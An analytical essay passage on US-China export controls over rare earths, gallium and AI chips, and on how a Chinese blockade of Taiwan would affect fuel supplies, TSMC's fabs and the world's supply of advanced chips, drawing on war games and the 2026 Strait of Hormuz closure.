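These markets are tiny. The United States spent about $15 million on gallium metal in 2025, less than Nvidia's daily revenue from licensed sales to China the following year. The Geological Survey's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* estimated that a complete ban on both metals would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01%. Individual buyers could be hurt much more than this average, since a radar factory can't make radars without gallium.

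### The rare-earth licences of April and October 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most countries, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. The seven include dysprosium, terbium, samarium and yttrium. The rule covers buyers in every country, and exporters have to say who will use the goods and what for. The licences let China cut off supply, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and learn which foreign factories depend on which magnets, which they call the panopticon effect.

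Shortages followed within weeks. Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan. E&E News' *Trump, Xi meeting could shape rare earths deal* adds aerospace, medical devices and wireless equipment to the industries affected. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip design software and jet engine parts, then lifted the restrictions by July in return for faster licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also tied the July decision to allow H20 sales to the magnet deal. China had got the United States to loosen an AI chip control by withholding magnets, a better result than Germany ever got from dyes.

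China's rules of 9 October 2025 went much further, adding five more rare earths along with refining equipment and technology. They would also have required a Chinese licence for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, such as a $500 electric motor containing 50 cents' worth. Officials would have reviewed sales for advanced chips, and for the machines that make them, case by case. The licence requirement for foreign-made goods was China's version of the American foreign direct product rule. It would have been hard to enforce in a Mexican motor factory, but a manufacturer that ignored it would have risked losing its supply of magnets.

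### The affiliates rule and the truce

China acted ten days after the United States had extended its own controls. Until then, a company on BIS's Entity List could buy through a subsidiary that was not listed. The affiliates rule of September 2025 automatically applies the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones (Federal Register, 2025). Stakes are added together, so two listed firms with 25% each are enough. The rule also follows chains of ownership. If a listed firm owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the third is covered too, even though the listed firm's indirect stake in it is only 25%.

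Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods in response to the October rules. After he and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the United States suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026. China suspended the October rules for a year and also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China kept the April licence requirements and its ban on dual-use exports to American military users, according to Global Times (2026).

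The two governments described the bargain differently. The White House said China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) points out that the White House dropped that claim after the two leaders met again in May 2026. It said only that China would address shortages of yttrium and a few other metals. China's account of the meeting did not mention rare earths.

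Miningmx's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that China sent the United States 512 tonnes of magnets in August 2026, 13% less than a year earlier. That was far from a cut-off, but some materials were very scarce. In November, yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and $9 in China, according to figures from the investment firm Sprott in ChinaTechNews' *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). A smuggler could in principle have bought a tonne for $9,000 and sold it for $1.65 million, so such a gap can't last unless China is enforcing its controls well. However, a price based on a few small sales may exaggerate the shortage.

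Some of the enforcement was informal. *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (Smith, 2026) cites three sources who said suppliers were refusing American orders because they feared trouble with the Chinese government. Such refusals are hard for the United States to complain about, because no official has forbidden the shipments.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to extend their truce by two months beyond 9 November. On that day, the Bureau of Industry and Security postponed the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended its pause on the October rules to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Later in November, China also extended the separate suspension for gallium,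 germanium and antimony to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released its rule on rented AI chips. It was their third meeting of the year. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm hour of talks, but the two leaders did not extend the truce. The next day the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that any extension depended largely on whether rare earths arrived "in the volume and pace that we need". EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) reports that the two sides had earlier agreed on two six-month extensions but settled for two months because of doubts about compliance. Greer expected an eventual extension, and argued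 that any Chinese retaliation for the chip rule would be disproportionate because the rule only closed loopholes.

### How long replacement takes

| Good and buyer | Cut off from | Replacement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyes, United States | 1915 | Near pre-war quantity by 1917 or 1918, some colours only in the 1920s | 2 to 3 years for most |
| Potash, United States | 1915 | A fifth of pre-war use by 1918, large mines from 1931 | 16 years |
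| Rare-earth magnets, countries outside China | 2025 | Planned plants meet under a fifth of world demand by 2035 | Over 10 years |
| EUV machines, China | 2019 | Volume production forecast for 2036 to 2044 | 17 to 25 years |

The magnet forecast is less bad than it looks, because Chinese factories use a large share of the world's magnets. If the rest of the world needed 40% of the total, plants meeting 18% of world demand would cover nearly half of that. Military needs are smaller. At August's rate, the United States would import about 6,100 tonnes of Chinese magnets a year. If its weapons makers needed a tenth as much, one medium-sized factory could supply them, provided it could get dysprosium and terbium.

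Japan's experience also suggests that refineries can be built in less than ten years. China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, although it denied imposing an embargo. Japan then lent money to the Australian company Lynas, whose refinery in Malaysia started up about two years later. By the end of the decade Japan had reduced its dependence on China from around 90% to around 60%, but it made little progress after that. In October 2026 Japanese officials and traders were again warning of shortages within months, this time of yttrium, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026).

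The chemistry of separating rare earths has been in textbooks for decades. Producers outside China lack experienced staff, permits and a customer willing to pay more than the Chinese price for twenty years. A government can supply at least the permits and the customer. Money has helped China much less with EUV machines, so the American chokepoint will probably outlast the Chinese one. But the Chinese one does damage sooner, because a car factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks, while a data centre that can't buy new chips keeps running on its old ones.

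### Restraint or separation

The best evidence that mutual dependence restrains governments comes from the autumn of 2025. By mid-November, the United States and China had suspended two of the broadest export control rules either had ever written. The loosening of the H20 chip rules that July is further evidence.

But the restraint covers only part of the conflict. The United States kept its controls on chipmaking machines and memory throughout the truce, and released the rule on rented chips a week after extending the truce. China kept the April licences. Both governments mainly gave up measures they had introduced a few weeks before, so some of the restraint may have been ordinary bargaining, in which each side makes a threat so it can trade it for concessions. A better test would be whether a government gives up a rule it has relied on for years.

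Separation is also under way. The Defense Department guarantees the American mining company MP Materials $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, and pays the difference when the market price is lower. MP booked $8.1 million from the guarantee in the third quarter of 2026, a small sum compared with the cost of closing a car factory. Project Blue's *USA bolsters downstream germanium refining capabilities for military applications* (2026) reports that the US government gave the metals company 5N Plus $18.1 million in January 2026 to expand germanium refining in Utah to 20 tonnes a year. The United States consumed about 30 tonnes of germanium in 2021.

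The truce works against these projects. S&P Global's *Germanium Market Report* (2026) estimates that the planned refineries will need a price of $2,100 to $2,300 a kilogram in 2028 to stay in business. They would be very profitable at the 2025 price of $4,100 but would lose at least $700 a kilogram at the 2023 price of $1,392. China could bring back the 2023 price by selling freely. The Nebraska potash works failed this way after 1918, as did Molycorp, which had reopened the main American rare-earth mine after the scare of 2010 and went bankrupt in 2015.

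Mutual dependence thus seems to restrain both governments from month to month, while giving each a reason to end that dependence over a decade. Because the truce is renewed two months at a time, private investors cannot count on either cheap Chinese supplies or lasting high prices. They are likely to wait unless a government guarantees the price, so public money will affect how quickly the United States ends its dependence more than what the two presidents say about their friendship.

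## A blockade of Taiwan and the supply of advanced chips

The United States and China have so far used laws and licences to withhold chips and rare earths from each other. China could also stop the supply of advanced chips by force. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge* puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced AI chips at over 90%. China claims the island as its own, and the island imports nearly all its fuel by sea.

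### New fabs in Arizona and Japan

TSMC is building fabs abroad, but about 70% of its new plants will be in Taiwan. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call, TSMC will build 13 plants for leading-edge chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad.

| TSMC site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | Since late 2025 |
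| Tainan, Taiwan, two new fabs | 3 nm | First half of 2027 and first half of 2028 |
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |

Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced processes, but they make few of the leading AI chips. A designer switching to either company would have to redesign the chip, which usually takes more than a year.

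TSMC's first Arizona fab can make the processors for Nvidia's B200, but the first of these wafers, finished in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona as part of an investment that it raised to $265 billion in July 2026 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). The largest AI chips need packages several times the area that a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that he thought no other company was mass-producing packages five times that area.

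### Twelve days of gas

China could begin with a quarantine instead of a blockade. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explains that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war. He says China could present it as domestic law enforcement. Its coast guard might order ships to stop at Chinese ports for inspection, much as British patrols sent neutral ships to Kirkwall. If China let ships that complied continue to Taiwan, the fabs could keep running, but Taiwan would need China's permission to get its fuel.

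Shipowners might keep their ships away before they knew which kind of operation it was. Hanacek and Richards, in *Asymmetric Spending*, cite the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, where a few strikes, some harassment and uncertain insurance were enough to deter ships.

Taiwan would run out of natural gas first. Companies have to store it as a very cold liquid, and Taiwan has only three terminals that can receive it. CSIS gives these figures for reserves and for each fuel's share of electricity generation.

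| Fuel | Share of electricity, 2025 | Reserve at the normal rate of use |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 48% | 12 days |
| Coal | 35% | 40 days |
| Crude oil | Very little | 140 days |

If no ships arrive, Taiwan's gas stocks would last 12 days, or 24 if it halves its gas use. Nothing could replace the gas that quickly. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and cannot restart one before 2028. A new law requires 14 days of gas from 2027, which adds only two days. Taiwan therefore fails the stock test on fuel by years unless ships get through.

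Aircraft could not bring in the gas. An ordinary tanker carries about 70,000 tonnes, as much as 700 large cargo planes, and Taiwan needs roughly one tanker a day. Finished chips would be much easier to fly out. Even installed in servers, 80,000 H200s would fill only about 13 planes. South Korean memory, Japanese photoresist and spare parts for the machines could also be flown in, as long as China left the airports open, insurers covered the flights, and ASML was willing to send engineers into a war zone.

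The government could keep the fabs running for some weeks by cutting off other users. TSMC takes about 9% of Taiwan's electricity. Once the gas ran out, roughly half the normal supply would remain, and TSMC would need 18% of it. Once the coal ran out too, around 20% would remain, and TSMC would need 45% of that, in competition with hospitals and water pumps. According to Asia Business Daily's *Prolonged Iran War Could Lead to Power Shortages*, the consultancy Oxford Economics similarly concluded in March 2026 that chipmakers could get priority for electricity for a while, but that a long disruption would inevitably reduce their output.

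Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On* describes a more hopeful model by an analyst named Chao. He calculates that reserves and renewable energy could supply about 90 terawatt-hours over a year, a third of normal use, and that Taiwan could cut its demand by 70% in wartime. But 70 of the 90 terawatt-hours come from a target for renewables in 2027. In 2025 renewables supplied 13% of Taiwan's electricity, or about 35 terawatt-hours. With that figure, the total falls to

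20 + 35 = 55 terawatt-hours,

or about 20% of normal use.

### Twenty-six war games

In *Lights Out?*, Cancian (2025) describes 26 war games that he and his colleagues ran at CSIS. The games were set in 2028 and covered up to 20 weeks of blockade. In 21 of them, the designers fixed how far each side would escalate, from Chinese boarding parties up to missile attacks on bases and the mainland. In the other five, the players decided. Each week, computer models calculated which merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan, and how their cargoes affected electricity and the economy. The designers assumed that Taiwan would resist and that nobody would use nuclear weapons.

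In every game, natural gas ran out after about ten days, coal after seven weeks and oil after twenty weeks, unless convoys brought more. Food was not a problem. Taiwan could defeat a blockade enforced only by the Chinese coast guard. But when American forces stayed out, Chinese submarines and mines sank 40% of the ships heading for the island. At that rate, a ship would have about a 22% chance (0.6³) of surviving three trips, so ordinary shipping companies would stay away, and Taiwan and the United States would need ships of their own.

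Convoys escorted by the US Navy usually kept Taiwan supplied, but losses were very heavy. In one game, electricity fell to 35% of normal before recovering fully, but Taiwan and the United States lost over a hundred merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Two of the five games in which players could choose freely ended in a general war.

The designers calculated how much electricity Taiwan would have in week eight if nothing got through the blockade. It would still have 80% of its electricity with larger stocks and other preparations, but 20% if it had instead moved further from coal and nuclear power towards gas and renewables.

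The 26 war games show what could happen under their designers' assumptions, but they cannot give reliable odds. Their fuel calculations are more reliable than their battle results, but probably understate the harm to the chip industry, because the models used weekly totals and a one-second power cut can ruin wafers.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Part of this happened in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. Iran struck gas plants in Qatar, and the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) reports that Qatar had supplied 34% of Taiwan's liquefied gas, enough for 16% of its electricity, and 86% of its helium, which fabs use for cooling and finding leaks. Dependence on Qatar had been growing. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's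 rare-gas imports four years earlier at 46%.

The fabs kept running. Suppliers redirected gas cargoes to Taiwan, including some meant for Japan and South Korea, and by May the government said it had enough gas until September and had seen no shortage of electricity or oil (Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026)). According to Simorre, the state gas importer expected extra costs of about $6.5 billion by the summer. The government held down electricity prices, so users had little reason to use less electricity.

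Helium was harder to replace, since the loss of Qatar's output removed about 30% of the world's supply. By July the United States had become Taiwan's main source (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). TSMC also had safety stocks and could recycle up to 80 or 90% of its helium. A fab that recovers 80% needs a fifth as much new helium, so its stock lasts five times as long. Smaller chipmakers without recycling equipment faced longer waits and thinner margins. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company closing a plant.

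Taiwan lost one large energy supplier in 2026, as Germany did in 2022, and found others with the help of neighbours who wanted the fabs to keep working. In July Taiwan's economy ministry cited this kind of resilience to dismiss a warning by Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, that an energy cut-off in Taiwan could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026)). But a blockade would also stop the American and Australian tankers, so the events of 2026 do not refute his warning.

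### How long chip buyers could wait

TSMC reported 82 days of inventory in October 2026, which sounds like a useful reserve. But much of that is unfinished wafers, and a blockade would trap them in Taiwan. Buyers could count only on finished chips already abroad. If they held three months' worth, and fabs elsewhere could still supply 10% of what they needed, the stock would last

3 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 3.3 months.

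The first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, with TSMC's full help. TSMC says that a new process takes five to seven years to develop, build and bring up to volume. The world would therefore fail the test on chips by at least three years. The 10% figure is also generous as long as Arizona's wafers depend on packaging in Taiwan.

Some substitution would be possible. AI companies could outbid phone makers for the output of the Arizona fab, and chips already in data centres would go on working. The loss would show up as growth that did not happen. Suppose the world's AI computing power would normally double every year, reaching four times its present level after two years. If only a tenth of the new chips arrived, it would reach

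1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 1.3 times,

about a third of what companies had planned for.

### Who would lose most

In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics modelled a blockade that cut Taiwan off from foreign trade. It counted the lost chips, disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and falling financial markets. In the first year, output would fall by 12.2% in Taiwan, 8.9% in China, 3.3% in the United States and 5% worldwide. On those figures China would also lose more than the United States in dollars, roughly $1.6 trillion against $0.9 trillion.

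China's loss in this model depends heavily on how far Western countries would restrict trade with it, which nobody knows. Even without counting sanctions or any military response, Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion in sales by companies that need Taiwanese chips.

Both estimates are now probably too low for the United States, because they predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's quarterly revenue rose about 2.7-fold in three years, to $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Chips for data centres and other high-performance computing brought in 68% of that, and American companies buy most of these chips.

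For AI computing alone, the United States would lose far more from a blockade than China, which already gets few of TSMC's best chips. A blockade could stop the American lead from growing, but China would not overtake the United States soon. At less than 4% of Nvidia's output, Huawei would need at least 25 years to match what Nvidia made in 2026 alone. Huawei would also lose any foreign memory it still gets.

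A blockade of Taiwan would be very different from the blockade of Germany. In 1914 the Allies cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate but went on buying it themselves, and the mines needed little more than workers, fuel and a port. China could not easily keep Taiwan's chips for itself. The fabs would produce nothing without electricity, and a war could wreck them. Even if China captured them intact, it would still need Dutch engineers, Japanese chemicals and American software to run them, and ASML can reportedly switch off its EUV machines remotely.

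### Whether chips deter an attack

Taiwanese and American commentators often call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield", partly meaning that China's need for the chips will keep it from attacking. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) raise the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine might deter a war over Taiwan better than aircraft carriers would. The economic estimates give this some support, since a loss of nearly 9% of output would be severe even for a government that does not face voters.

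Germany's example is discouraging, though. It went to war in 1914 expecting both a blockade and a quick victory, and China's leaders could make the same mistake.

The shield is also supposed to give the United States a reason to defend Taiwan. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, is wary of this, and the worry is reasonable, because dependence on Taiwan's chips could draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power. That dependence could also have the opposite effect, since a government whose industries run out of chips in three months might well prefer a quick settlement on China's terms to a long fight. Cancian recommends preparing for a blockade partly so that other countries will not press Taiwan to give in so that trade can restart.

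Swift warns against crediting any policy with deterrence just because no attack has happened. Peace in the Taiwan Strait is consistent with the shield theory, but also with China being unready or waiting for a political settlement. The fabs in Arizona may eventually provide a test. As they open, the United States will have less reason to fight for Taiwan's chips, and China will gain less leverage by threatening their supply.

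Export controls could make an attack on Taiwan more likely, because China would lose less by stopping production of TSMC's best chips if it already cannot buy them. When the United States restricted oil exports to Japan, Japan chose to fight before its stocks ran down. China is less constrained, since it can still buy most of the chips it needs for phones and cars, and AI chips are a small part of the trade that an attack would put at risk.

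The controls could also make an attack less likely. China would gain little by capturing the fabs, because the controls restrict machines and servicing. If the controls can slow the Chinese military, that would also reduce the likelihood of an attack.

The two effects may roughly cancel out in ordinary times. The balance would change if Chinese leaders came to believe that the American lead in AI was about to become decisive. A blockade would then be one of the few ways to stop that lead from growing, and they might accept the damage to their own economy. People who publicly argue for strict controls because the lead could be decisive also tell Beijing what it might lose by waiting.
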